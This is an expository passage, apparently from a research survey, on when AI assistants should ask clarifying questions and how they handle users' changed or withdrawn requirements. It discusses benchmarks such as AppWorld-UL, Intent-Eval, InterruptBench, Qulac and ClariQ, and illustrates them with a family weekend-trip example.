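Users can also tell the assistant when they want it to check with them. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes such requests in a benchmark of 516 tasks across nine simulated apps. In one task, a user asks the assistant to buy some things for their brother, who has sent the money. The brother often forgets to mention items, so the user wants the assistant to check with them if the payment doesn't match the total price. The amounts differ, and when the assistant asks, the user finds out that the brother also wanted a paper shredder.

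In another task, the user wants to return some recent orders but asks the assistant to confirm before returning anything gift-wrapped, and to give the product name and order number when asking. Two products are gift-wrapped. The user decides to keep a pair of hiking socks for a friend and return a ukulele. In a third task, the user wants to buy a coffee maker, and nothing about the purchase meets the user's condition for confirmation. If the assistant asks anyway, the simulated user replies that it didn't have to.

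A condition like these helps an assistant know when to ask. GPT-5.5, running as an agent that writes code to operate the apps, asked 75% of the necessary questions in tasks with a confirmation condition, compared with 51% in tasks where it had to notice that the request was ambiguous. It completed 59% of the confirmation tasks and 38% of the ambiguous ones. When it had all the user's answers in advance, it completed 77% of the confirmation tasks and 83% of the ambiguous ones. Failing to get the right information therefore accounts for much more of the difficulty in the ambiguous tasks than in the confirmation tasks.

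However, the conditions were far from a complete solution. The best agent on the confirmation tasks used Qwen 3.7 Max and completed only 68% of them. It completed all three versions of only 41% of the scenarios, so an assistant that asks correctly about one gift-wrapped order may not do so the next time.

The parents could set a condition of their own, such as "Check with me before you book anything the children can't attend." The assistant should then ask about the jazz show, whether or not it thinks the goal has changed. But the parents would have to anticipate the problem, and someone who has forgotten that a late show is bad for small children probably won't have set a condition about it.

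### A good question for the family trip

After the user asks for the wine-pairing dinner and the late jazz show, the assistant could write:

> The wine dinner and the late show would be hard with the children. Should I plan Saturday evening for just the two of you, for the whole family, or for everyone at an early dinner and then just the two of you at the show?

The first sentence states the conflict, so the user knows why the assistant is asking. Parents can then reply that they have booked a babysitter, or realize that they forgot about bedtime.

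The options cover the likely readings, including one that keeps both the family evening and the jazz. Without that option, the user might think they had to choose between the two. Each option leads to a different plan, so the answer will be useful. Because "yes" isn't a sensible reply, the question also prevents careless agreement, which could lead the assistant to buy the wrong tickets.

Some evidence suggests that options make questions easier to answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) reports a study of people helping software work out what program they wanted. Participants answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately, and slightly faster, than questions that required them to supply the program's output for an example input. Typing out that output could be laborious, so the advantage over an ordinary question in words may be smaller. The right answer can also be missing from the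 list. If the children are staying at home all weekend, the user has to notice that no option covers this. The assistant should accept an answer outside the list, and it shouldn't offer a list if it has no idea what the user is likely to mean.

In its message, the assistant asks only who is coming on Saturday evening. It may also need to know whether the parents want help finding a babysitter and which show they prefer, but those questions matter only if the parents are going out alone, not if they are taking the children to dinner and skipping the show.

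Choosing the most useful question can save time as well as improve the result. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask about missing details in requests for images. For a picture of a family at breakfast, it might ask about the food or about the wood of the table, which matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. In a study with 76 people, the trained model helped participants match a reference image more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and less total time. Each question was meant to seek a single detail, but the researchers didn't compare this with asking for several at once, so the result supports asking about the details that matter most, not any particular number of details per question.

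### Questions that leave the doubt unresolved

Small changes in wording can produce an answer that doesn't help.

| Question | Possible reply | What the assistant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me a bit more about Saturday evening?" | "Somewhere we can walk to." | Whether the children are coming |
| "Are the children coming, do you have a babysitter, and should I still avoid crowds?" | "Yes." | Which question the user answered |
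| "Now that it's a trip for two, should I remove the petting zoo?" | "No, leave it in." | Whether the children are coming, or the parents just like goats |

The vague question leaves out the reason for asking. The user can't tell that the children are the issue, so they describe whatever comes to mind. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues found this problem among the agents they tested. Some recognised that they needed help but didn't explain what was blocking them, so the simulated user couldn't give useful guidance.

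A compound question can fail even when the user wants to help, because someone reading it on a phone may answer only the last part. A full answer can also confuse the agent. In AppWorld-UL, some agents asked several questions in one step and then lost track of which reply belonged to which question.

Asking the same questions one by one also has a drawback, because each message interrupts the user again. *LHAW* lists three problems with asking during a long task: the interruption, the delay, and the loss of confidence that comes with too many questions. If the assistant needs several unrelated answers, a short numbered list is probably better than several interruptions. For the trip, asking who is coming should settle most of the other questions.

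In its question about the petting zoo, the assistant treats a possible change as an established one. It also overstates the change, because the user asked for an adult evening and the assistant describes the whole weekend as a trip for two. A user who hurriedly replies "yes" would lose an activity that the assistant included for the children, and even an honest "no" would be hard to interpret.

A request for approval needs more detail than a question about the goal. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the assistant get everything ready, state exactly what it will do and what will change, and then ask. If it only asks "Are you sure?", the user can't tell what they are approving. It could instead say, "I'm about to buy two non-refundable tickets for the 10 p.m. show, with none for the children. Should I go ahead?" A parent who expected the children to come may well notice the mistake.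 The assistant shouldn't need to ask this if the user has already said that the show is for two and told it to buy the tickets.

### How questions affect what users check

Answering even a well-timed, clearly worded question may make people check the resulting work less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 participants and six everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock.

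Each participant worked through three of the six decisions with what looked like a chatbot. Every decision had three parts, and each part had a strict requirement and a preference that the participant hadn't yet stated. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the related preference was whether to install it oneself or have someone else do it.

Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the chatbot's recommendation, and the other half saw a recommendation straight away. Zheng and colleagues had prepared the recommendations in advance so they could control the mistakes. Each participant received three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a participant who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan that allowed this but depended on a bracket that would take two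 weeks to arrive. Participants could find every mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements on their screen.

For participants who answered questions, one of the two mistakes was on a topic the chatbot had asked about, and the other was on the topic it hadn't. Participants then either accepted the recommendation or marked the passages they wanted to change.

| | No questions | Two questions |
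|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty passages left unmarked | 57% | 66% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for faulty passages (*p* = 0.12). The better evidence of a side effect is that participants who had answered questions accepted more faulty recommendations as a whole. They also felt that the chatbot understood them better and reported less need to double-check its work, although they didn't report significantly more trust in it.

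The questions had benefits. Participants who answered them asked for fewer changes based on personal preference (in 11% of cases, compared with 19%) and accepted more of the correct recommendations. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups (24 and 22 percentage points), so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations in general, rather than worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

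The effect was concentrated on the topics the chatbot had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned one of those topics, and 43% when it concerned a topic the chatbot had not asked about. The second figure was close to the 39% accepted by people who had answered no questions. Participants also identified the mistake in writing less often when the chatbot had asked about that topic (23% compared with 37%).

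Less careful checking is only one possible explanation. Recommendations matched participants' stated preferences on the topics they had been asked about and followed a randomly chosen preference on the others, so people may have accepted a faulty passage partly because they liked the rest of it. They may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. Whatever the reason, more people accepted a plan that broke a requirement.

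### What this adds to the cost of a question

In the earlier calculation, *c* covered the user's effort and the delay caused by a question. It should also include the mistakes that users might have caught if the assistant hadn't asked. Let *m* be the probability that the new plan contains a mistake on the topic of the question, and let *M* be the loss if the user accepts the mistake. Based on the difference between 60% and 39%, asking would add about 0.21*mM* to *c*.

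Suppose the assistant learns that the parents are going out alone and replans Saturday evening. The new plan has a one in ten chance of breaking another requirement, perhaps by putting the dinner too far from the show, and accepting such a plan would lose 6, as much as a lost evening. This side effect adds 0.21 × 0.1 × 6, or about 0.13, so the expected loss from asking rises from 1 to 1.13. That is still much less than the 2.4 the assistant would expect to lose by silently keeping the old goal. The side effect would cancel the advantage of asking only if *mM*, which is 0.6 here, were about 6.7, more than the loss from a certain lost evening.

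This estimate uses invented losses and a single experiment, but it suggests that the side effect is rarely a good reason to avoid an important question. The side effect matters more when a question is barely worth asking, or when the assistant makes frequent or serious mistakes. The assistant can reduce the harm by checking its work more carefully on the topics it has asked about, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

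The experiment's results may not apply directly to changes of goal. Its questions were about preferences compatible with every requirement, so they gave participants no reason to look at the requirements again. If the assistant mentions in its question that the late show would be hard with the children there, the parents do have a reason to look again, and might check the new plan more carefully. But once they have explained about the babysitter, they may feel the matter is settled and never notice that the show ends an hour after the babysitter has to leave. The participants also had nothing personal at stake, whereas parents planning their own weekend might read more carefully whether or not the assistant asked them anything.

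## Applying the answer and dropping the old goal

Suppose the assistant asks who is coming on Saturday evening, and the user replies, "Just the two of us. My mother will have the kids until we get back." The itinerary still includes an early family dinner, and the conversation still contains the request for a weekend that suits small children. The assistant has to update the goal, stop following the requirements that the answer replaced, and redo the parts of the plan that depended on them.

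If the assistant fails to apply the user's answer, the question was wasted. Misapplying a correct answer can do the same harm as getting a wrong one, so both errors count towards the limit of one in six in the earlier ticket example.

### Adding, deleting and replacing requirements

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat the user's goal as a set of requirements, *G*, which the user can edit in three ways:

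- Add(*g*) puts in a new requirement, giving *G* ∪ {*g*}.
- Delete(*g*) takes one out, giving *G* \ {*g*}.
- Replace(*g*, *g*′) swaps one for another, giving (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}.

In the family trip example, the jazz request adds a wine dinner and a late show. What else changes depends on the user's answer.

| Answer | Edits | Parts of the plan to redo |
|---|---|---|
| "Just the two of us on Saturday evening." | Replace "the whole family takes part in everything" with "the whole family takes part in everything except Saturday evening" | The family dinner, and perhaps an early start on Sunday |
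| "The kids are staying at home all weekend." | Replace "the whole family" with "two adults"; delete "activities suit the children" | The petting zoo, the family room and most of the meals |
| "I forgot about bedtime. Skip the jazz." | Delete the late show | The time of the wine dinner, which may also be too late for the children |

The first answer doesn't mention Sunday. But if the assistant planned Sunday breakfast for eight o'clock because everyone would be in bed by nine on Saturday, the breakfast depended on the old plan for Saturday evening. The assistant can find such items only if it knows why each one is in the plan. Zhang and colleagues point out that these leftover conclusions can survive in a summary of the conversation because they look consistent with the rest of it.

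Dropping a requirement doesn't rule out options that meet it. If the children stay at home, the assistant no longer has to choose places they would enjoy, but the parents may still like the petting zoo. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is still following a withdrawn requirement or has satisfied it by chance. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) tested models on formatting rules, such as writing without commas. They call a response that still satisfies a withdrawn rule a "relapse", and count only rules that the model satisfies by chance at most 10% of the time.

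The assistant can't avoid this by reading only the latest message. "Just the two of us" doesn't mention crowds or a child's nut allergy. In *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, most of the difficulty with longer conversations came from those where users revised a request. But in all 22 comparisons, systems given only the last message did worse than those given the full conversation.

### How a change of mind affects accuracy

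Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Intent-Eval to measure how well models follow the requirements that remain in effect. It has 414 tasks involving mathematics, code, databases and calls to software tools. A simulated user reveals each task over several messages. One task is the earlier shopping example, in which a chef buys four bags of onions. Once the user has mentioned the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

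- **Original:** The user goes on to give the weight and the price.
- **Neutral:** The user first asks two questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation.
- **Retained:** The user suggests two bags, then says, "Ignore that revision."
- **Revised:** The user makes the same suggestion, then accepts it.

The correct answer changes only in the revised conversation, and only the final response counts. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models.

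| Conversation | Accuracy | Difference from original, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.43% | – |
| Neutral | 51.00% | −4.43 |
| Revised | 49.88% | −5.55 |
| Retained | 47.37% | −8.06 |

Much of the loss may come from the extra messages. Compared with the neutral conversation, an accepted change lowered accuracy by only 1.12 points and a rejected one by 3.63. But the extra messages don't explain all of the loss, because when Chen and colleagues put the task, the suggestion and the decision into a single message, accuracy was still 5.74 points lower after an acceptance and 7.52 points lower after a rejection than when they stated the resulting task directly. The revised tasks weren't much harder than the originals, since models solved 90.85% of them when they were stated directly, compared with 91.73% of the originals.

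These losses are small next to the 36 points that models lost when the user spread the original task over several messages. They vary widely between models. A rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by about 2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better after an accepted change than in the original conversation, but 7 points worse after the neutral questions.

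In some of the errors, models clearly used the wrong version of a requirement. In one task, two people each complete 20 jobs, earning $0.80 and $0.50 per job, and the user asks for the difference in their pay. The user suggests raising the first rate to $0.90, then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. In another task, the user raises a car payment from 20% to 21% of a paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept using 20%.

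To see how common this was, Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved in the original conversation but failed after a suggestion. Across ten models, 60% of the new errors after a rejected suggestion contained the rejected content, and 31% of those after an accepted suggestion contained the requirement it had replaced. Their check included explanations and code comments, so some responses may have mentioned the old content without using it. Most errors after an accepted suggestion didn't contain the old requirement, so they probably had another cause.

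Repeated changes of mind lowered accuracy more. With four models, four rejected suggestions about the same requirement lowered it by about 21 points, compared with 8 points for four pairs of neutral questions. An assistant may therefore need to be more careful with a user who rejects four plans for Saturday evening than with one who changes the plan once.

### Could a clarifying question mislead the model?

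An assistant that asks "Are the children coming, or is it just the two of you?" introduces a possible new goal. If the user replies that the children are coming, the rejected alternative remains in the model's context, much as in a retained conversation. The question could therefore make the model more likely to plan for two by mistake.

Intent-Eval doesn't test this, because the user makes every suggestion. The user also asks the neutral questions, so the 4.43-point loss doesn't measure the effect of an assistant asking for clarification. A model may treat an option in its own question differently from a user's suggestion. The user's answer may also help, because "They're coming" states the current goal, whereas "Ignore that revision" requires the model to look back for it. The jazz request has already disturbed the conversation, whether or not the model asks.

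The assistant could reduce the risk by asking "Who is coming on Saturday evening?", which invites the user to state the goal. It could then confirm the answer with "Dinner for four on Saturday, then" rather than "So it's not just the two of you."

Some evidence suggests that mentioning the old goal can backfire. Varshney and Yadav tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with and without accurate lists of the user's formatting rules. Its relapse rate was 13.0% with no list, 14.8% with a list of only the active rules, and 38.0% when the list also gave the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. But Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, found that a one-sentence note about a withdrawn requirement reduced relapse in a coding test with Qwen3-8B. The effect of naming the old goal may therefore depend on the model, the task or the wording. Stating the current goal seems safer, but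 an assistant needn't avoid every mention of the old one.

### Why the old goal keeps its influence

Language models process text in order, and later words can't change a model's internal representation of earlier ones. When the user replaces New York with Brooklyn, the representation of "New York" stays the same. The model has to work out which location is current when it needs to use one.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied this in eight models, using conversations about tasks such as making bookings. After the user changed a value, simple classifiers could still identify the old value from the model's activity at the point where the user first mentioned it, with 87% to 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

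They also measured how much the old mention affected the model's choice by preventing the model from attending to it. This lowered the model's preference for the old value over the alternative by an average of 14.7 log-probability units when that value was still current, and by 6.3 when the user had replaced it. Some drop is unavoidable because the value appears nowhere else, so the difference between the two figures matters more than either alone. The difference shows that an update weakens the old mention's influence, while the 6.3 drop suggests that some influence remains.

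Immediately after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. So if the user says that Saturday evening is just for two and then spends several messages on parking, the assistant should restate the current goal before it finishes the itinerary.

### Keeping a list of active requirements

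Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure the effect of changing goals. Its simulated users replace some requirements and withdraw others before asking for the final answer. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the benchmark only if following it would change the grade.

All eight models tested did worse in conversations with changes than when they received the final task in one message. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fully solved 59% of 125 tasks when they were stated directly and 18% in the conversations with the most changes.

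To check whether length alone explained this, they compared conversations with the same number of turns and similar amounts of user text. In the control, the user stated the final requirements at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 in the control, and 0.469 when the requirements changed.

Length alone therefore can't explain most of the loss. But the control also gives the model everything at the start, while the other conversations reveal the task gradually. Chen and colleagues found large losses from gradual disclosure even when nothing changed, so it probably causes some of the gap between 0.734 and 0.469. On the 21 mathematics problems, the score was 0.667 in both kinds of conversation.

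Zhang and colleagues then built StateForge, which maintains an explicit list of the active requirements and gives it to the model that does the task. It works in four steps:

1. After each user message, a language model called the tracker applies the user's additions, deletions and replacements to the list.
2. If a requirement goes, so do the conclusions drawn from it. The list separates what the user stated from what the tracker concluded, which makes these easier to find.
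3. StateForge inserts the list between the earlier conversation and the latest message, so the current requirements are close to the point where the model starts its answer.
4. A separate tracker records how the answer should be formatted. A final check compares the answer with that record and can request another attempt.

For the family trip, the list might contain "everyone has dinner together on Saturday" and the conclusion "dinner must finish by 7:30". When the user says the evening is just for two, the tracker should remove both. It should keep "avoid crowded attractions", which the user hasn't withdrawn, though a jazz club might need an exception.

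With the same Qwen model, StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467 on conversations of medium difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.17, so the true gain could be small. Two existing systems that summarise or compress the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can include both an old requirement and its replacement without making clear which applies.

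Even a perfect list wouldn't solve the whole problem. The model scored 0.549 when it received the true final requirements along with the conversation, well below the 0.778 it scored with a single message. Tack and colleagues found a similar shortfall for database questions. When the user switched tasks, restating the current goal at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the question directly. The remaining gap is consistent with the old text still influencing the model.

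StateForge's kind of list also may not be necessary. In a later comparison, StateForge scored 0.428, while a neutral recap with the same number of model calls and a matching token budget scored 0.441. The difference is well within the margin of error. The evidence supports reminding the model what the user currently wants, but doesn't show that removing conclusions one by one works better than a good recap.

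A poor list can be worse than none. With a 2-billion-parameter tracker, StateForge scored only 0.156. When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama 3.1 8B to write its own list before each answer, its lists were exactly right only 0.3% of the time, and the share of active rules it followed fell from 79% to 59%. An assistant can show the user a short version of the list, such as "Saturday evening for two, everything else for four, no crowds," so that the user can correct a mistake before the assistant builds on it.

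Zhu's system, ReBIND, goes further by compiling the active requirements into a single specification, as if the user had stated them all at once. In Zhu's test, a user asks for extra helper functions in some code and later withdraws one of them. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function about 1% of the time when the user had requested two functions, and 40% of the time when the user had requested eight. Compiling the requirements reduced this error substantially. Two stronger models never wrote the withdrawn function, even without this help, but they only had to leave out one clearly named function. Removing the children from Saturday evening is harder because the parts of the plan that depended on them may not be labeled.

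### Training the model to do this itself

Chen and colleagues tried to teach models to follow the current goal without an external list. Their method, Intent-OPSD, uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" receives the complete task in one message, with the user's decision already applied. If the chef ends up buying two bags, that message doesn't include the earlier number, four. The "student" receives the whole conversation and writes the answer. At each step of the answer, training compares the two copies' probabilities for the next piece of text and moves the student's towards the teacher's. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

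The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for four models. "Fine-tuning" means training on correct answers that the teacher wrote.

| Conversation | No training | Fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Neutral | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Revised | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Retained | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

Intent-OPSD raised overall accuracy by 10.81 points. It did much better than fine-tuning after accepted changes, but no better after rejected ones. Accuracy rose most in the original conversations, where the user never suggested a change, so the gap between original and retained conversations grew from about 15 points to 21. The training seems to have improved the models' handling of long conversations in general more than their ability to ignore a rejected suggestion.

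A model can identify the current goal without following it. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama 3.1 8B to list the active and withdrawn rules before it answered. For the kinds of rules it had seen in training, the list was exactly right in 92% of turns. But its relapse rate rose from 11.0% to 25.8%, apparently because the training made it better at following rules in general, including withdrawn ones. They then trained it on pairs of its own responses to prefer the one that satisfied the current rules over the other, which usually followed a withdrawn rule. This lowered the relapse rate to 4.2%, but accuracy on one standard test of following ordinary instructions fell from 72.5% to 66.0%.

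StateForge and Intent-OPSD have not been compared directly, and their reported gains come from different models, tasks and scores, so it is unclear which works better. StateForge can work with a model that the developer can't retrain, and people can check its list for mistakes, but it needs extra model calls. Intent-OPSD avoids those calls after training, but its teacher needs a complete and correct statement of what the user wants. The benchmark provides this statement, but in a real conversation someone would first have to work out whether the parents still care about crowds.

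### Changes announced in the middle of a task

By the time the user answers, the assistant may have taken actions as well as written text. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with InterruptBench, in which AI agents carry out 165 tasks on websites such as a map, a shop and a forum. Partway through a task, the user adds, revises or retracts a requirement. By default, this happens once the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took in an uninterrupted run.

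In one example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user says the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In a failed attempt, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the "From" field, so its answer describes the wrong route. In a successful attempt, the agent changes the field, recalculates the route and answers. Likewise, an assistant that removes "family dinner" from its task list still has to cancel the restaurant reservation.

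When the user added a requirement, the six models completed between 23% and 55% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing best. It also completed just over half when the user revised the request. The results for retractions are harder to interpret because agents often succeeded without receiving the retraction. These models are now more than a generation old, and some of the tasks would have been hard even without an interruption.

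Tack and colleagues tested three changes, separately and together: revealed details, revisions and task switches. The table shows GPT-5.5's percentage accuracy on mathematics problems and software repairs when each change occurs twice.

| What the user does | Mathematics | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| States the whole task at once | 99.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 90.0 |
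| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5 handled simple revisions well, such as when a user changed a value. Switching tasks caused more trouble in mathematics, perhaps because the model had to drop more of the old goal while keeping the details that still applied. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT-5.1 to state the user's current goal, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches. Some failures had little to do with understanding the goal. GPT-5.1's success on software repairs fell from 72% to zero when all three changes occurred, largely because it ran out of tool calls.

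### Why these tests don't cover ambiguous changes

In these tests, the user makes the change clear. The users in Tack and colleagues' benchmark introduce revisions with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that." Every message in InterruptBench is supposed to affect the correct answer, so the agent isn't meant to have to decide whether an update matters. An assistant that always adopted the latest message would choose the right goal every time, provided it kept the requirements that still applied. With the jazz request, the same assistant would be wrong whenever the parents had forgotten about bedtime.

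Intent-Eval is harder to pass this way because users reject some of their own suggestions, but they always announce their decision. None of the three benchmarks tests whether the model recognises an implicit conflict or asks a useful question about it. The user messages in Tack and colleagues' main tests follow a script, so a model that asked a question would get the next planned message instead of an answer.

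Poor results on explicit corrections are still evidence of how an agent will handle ambiguous changes. If it leaves the old address in place after an explicit correction, it will probably make similar mistakes after a user answers its question. Good results are weaker evidence, because the agent has to notice the ambiguity before it can ask. If it noticed only 40% of ambiguous changes and applied 95% of answers correctly, it could ask about and correctly handle at most 38% of the changes.

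## What conversational search datasets can test

Benchmarks such as Intent-Eval and InterruptBench change the user's goal but announce the change, so the assistant has nothing to ask about. Datasets from conversational search, where people look for information by talking to a system, contain ambiguous requests, clarifying questions about them, and users' answers, but the users never change their goals.

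### How Qulac was built

Someone who types "volvo" into a search engine might want reviews of a car, a dealer or spare parts. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, built a dataset from queries like this one. They called it Qulac, short for "questions for lack of clarity", and made it in four steps:

1. They took 198 queries from the TREC Web Track, a yearly test of search engines, using the years 2009 to 2012. Each query came with several information needs, which are short descriptions of what a person typing it might want.
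2. Crowd workers imagined that they were a conversational assistant. They looked through search results and autocomplete suggestions for a query, then wrote six questions that might reveal what the user wanted. Two workers did this for each query.
3. Two experts removed invalid and duplicate questions, matched the rest to the needs they addressed, and wrote new questions for needs that lacked a good one.
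4. Other workers received a query, one of its needs and one question, and answered as if they had that need. If the description didn't contain the answer, they marked the question "No answer".

The dataset has 762 topic-need pairs, 2,639 questions, and 10,277 question-answer pairs. The same question has a different answer for each need, so a system can't learn what the user wants from the query alone.

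Qulac has 57 ambiguous queries and 141 faceted ones, two kinds that Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff describe in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*. An ambiguous query has unrelated meanings. "The current" could refer to a radio programme in Minnesota, newspapers in New Jersey and Hartford, or a magazine in San Antonio, and the organisers assumed that someone who wanted one would have no interest in the others. A faceted query, such as "volvo", has one subject with many sides, and a person interested in one side may well be interested in another.

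To test a system on Qulac, researchers give it a query and let it choose a question from the collection. The system receives the stored answer, adds the words of the question and answer to its search, and ranks web pages. TREC's assessors had already judged which pages satisfied each need. The simplest measure is precision at 1, the share of searches in which the first result is relevant. nDCG@1 is also based only on the first result but gives more credit for a highly relevant page. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the first relevant page comes first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on.

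### What one ideal question achieved

Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues also measured how much a perfectly chosen question could help. For each need, they tried the available questions with their answers and kept whichever gave the best ranking. With that one question, the first result was relevant in 50% of searches, up from 19%. nDCG@1 rose by 173%, and mean reciprocal rank roughly doubled.

This is an upper bound, because the method chooses a question after seeing the answer and checking which pages are relevant, neither of which a real assistant can do. Each query has about 13 questions, and picking the best one would raise the score somewhat even if they differed only by luck. The result shows that a useful question usually existed, but not that an assistant could find it or that asking it would be better than showing the user several kinds of result. The measures also don't account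 for the burden on the user of answering a question.

Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues trained a model to choose questions without seeing the answers. In their main comparison, the model raised precision at 1 from 18% to 27%, while the ideal choice of questions reached 38%. Results improved for 45% of the information needs and got worse for 19%.

Some of the failures had little to do with the system's question. In one case, the user wanted to know how excessive heat affects dogs. The system asked whether they wanted advice on caring for a dog in hot weather, and they answered, "No, I want to know what happens when a dog is too hot." Any person would understand that, but the ranking became much worse, perhaps because the answer shared few words with the relevant pages. The scores therefore depend on both the quality of the question and how well a 2019 search engine could use the answer.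 A current language model could probably use this one without trouble.

### ClariQ: when to ask and what to ask

Almost every query in Qulac gives the system a reason to ask. Researchers therefore can't use it to find out whether a system knows when to keep quiet. ClariQ, a larger dataset that grew out of a research challenge called *ConvAI3* (2020), added requests that need no clarification. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, describe the full version, which has 298 topics. Experts rewrote the search queries as conversational requests and rated how much each one needed clarification:

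| Request | Need for clarification (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| "What is average charitable donation?" | 1 |
| "How to prepare for the GMAT?" | 2 |
| "What is von Willebrand Disease?" | 3 |
| "I'm looking for information on worm" | 4 |

Two annotators rated each request, and a third decided if they disagreed. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78.

ClariQ also has conversations with more than one question. In 499 of them, crowd workers answered up to three questions from a trained system. The researchers made about 1.6 million more by combining existing questions and answers about the same topic, which provides much more training data but no new user behaviour.

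Aliannejadi and colleagues tested the decision to ask separately from the choice of question. To test the decision to ask, they had models predict the rating from 1 to 4. The best model had an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and the other two scored 0.48 and 0.43. The model that scored 0.48 had reached 0.70 on the validation set, so that performance didn't carry over to new topics. The test set had only about 60 requests, so a few could change the scores noticeably.

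Choosing what to ask was also hard, and finding a question on the right subject was evidently much easier than finding one whose answer would help. The best model at finding relevant questions placed 87% of them among its top 30 suggestions. But when a model had to pick one question, the answer hardly improved the search. The first result was relevant in 22.7% of cases without a question, at most 24.5% with a question picked by one of the models tested, and 42.8% with the ideal question. On mean reciprocal rank, none of the trained models did better than asking nothing.

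These are old results from models far weaker than today's assistants, but using newer models doesn't remove the imbalance in ClariQ's labels. *Zero-Shot and Efficient Clarification Need Prediction in Conversational Search* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) merged ratings 2, 3 and 4 into a single "ask" label, which left 262 requests to ask about and 37 to answer. GPT-4o-mini, shown six examples, scored 77.4 on a version of F1 that weights each label by how common it is, and a small model trained on artificial queries scored 79.0. Both scores are lower than the roughly 82 that a system would get by asking about every request.

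The merged label is also a poor guide to whether a question is worth asking. By that label, the assistant should ask a clarifying question before telling someone how to prepare for the GMAT, a business school entrance exam, although most people would be happy with some general advice. The label is more useful as a sign that a request has several sides.

Researchers still use ClariQ. Bernard, Keller and Schaer (2026), in *CIR at iKAT SCAI 2026*, built a search agent that could call a separate model to predict whether to ask. They tried one predictor fine-tuned on ClariQ and one trained on Lu and colleagues' artificial queries. A language model rated how well each system took the initiative in conversations with simulated users, and the ratings averaged 3.2 and 3.0 out of 5. Bernard and colleagues consider the difference too small to favour either predictor, and they did not test a version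 without one.

### USi: a simulated user with one need

Qulac has no reply if a system rewords one of the dataset's questions or asks a new one. In *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022) built a user simulator called USi to answer such questions.

USi is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on questions and answers from Qulac and ClariQ. It was also trained to tell the correct answer from a wrong one taken from elsewhere in the data. It receives a description of the user's need, the original query and the system's question, and writes an answer. When a system asks whether the user wants the definition of angular cheilitis, a skin condition, USi's answer depends on the need it was given. If the need is treatment for a severe case, it replies, "no i want to know about treatment," and if the need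 is home remedies, it says so.

The researchers showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one by USi and one by a human. The difference in usefulness wasn't statistically significant, but the human answers seemed more natural. About half the comparisons were counted as ties because the two workers judging the pair disagreed. That is weaker evidence of equal quality than if both had found the answers equally good.

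Search results were also about the same with USi's answers as with human ones, but neither improved the top result much. On ClariQ's validation set, the first result was relevant in 17.6% of searches without a question, 18.4% with a human answer and 18.6% with USi's. Human answers helped more clearly further down the ranking, raising mean reciprocal rank by about 13%. The questions were ordinary ones from the dataset, not the best one for each need. These gains are therefore closer to what a system would get by asking any available question, whereas Qulac's 158% is what it could gain by always choosing the best one.

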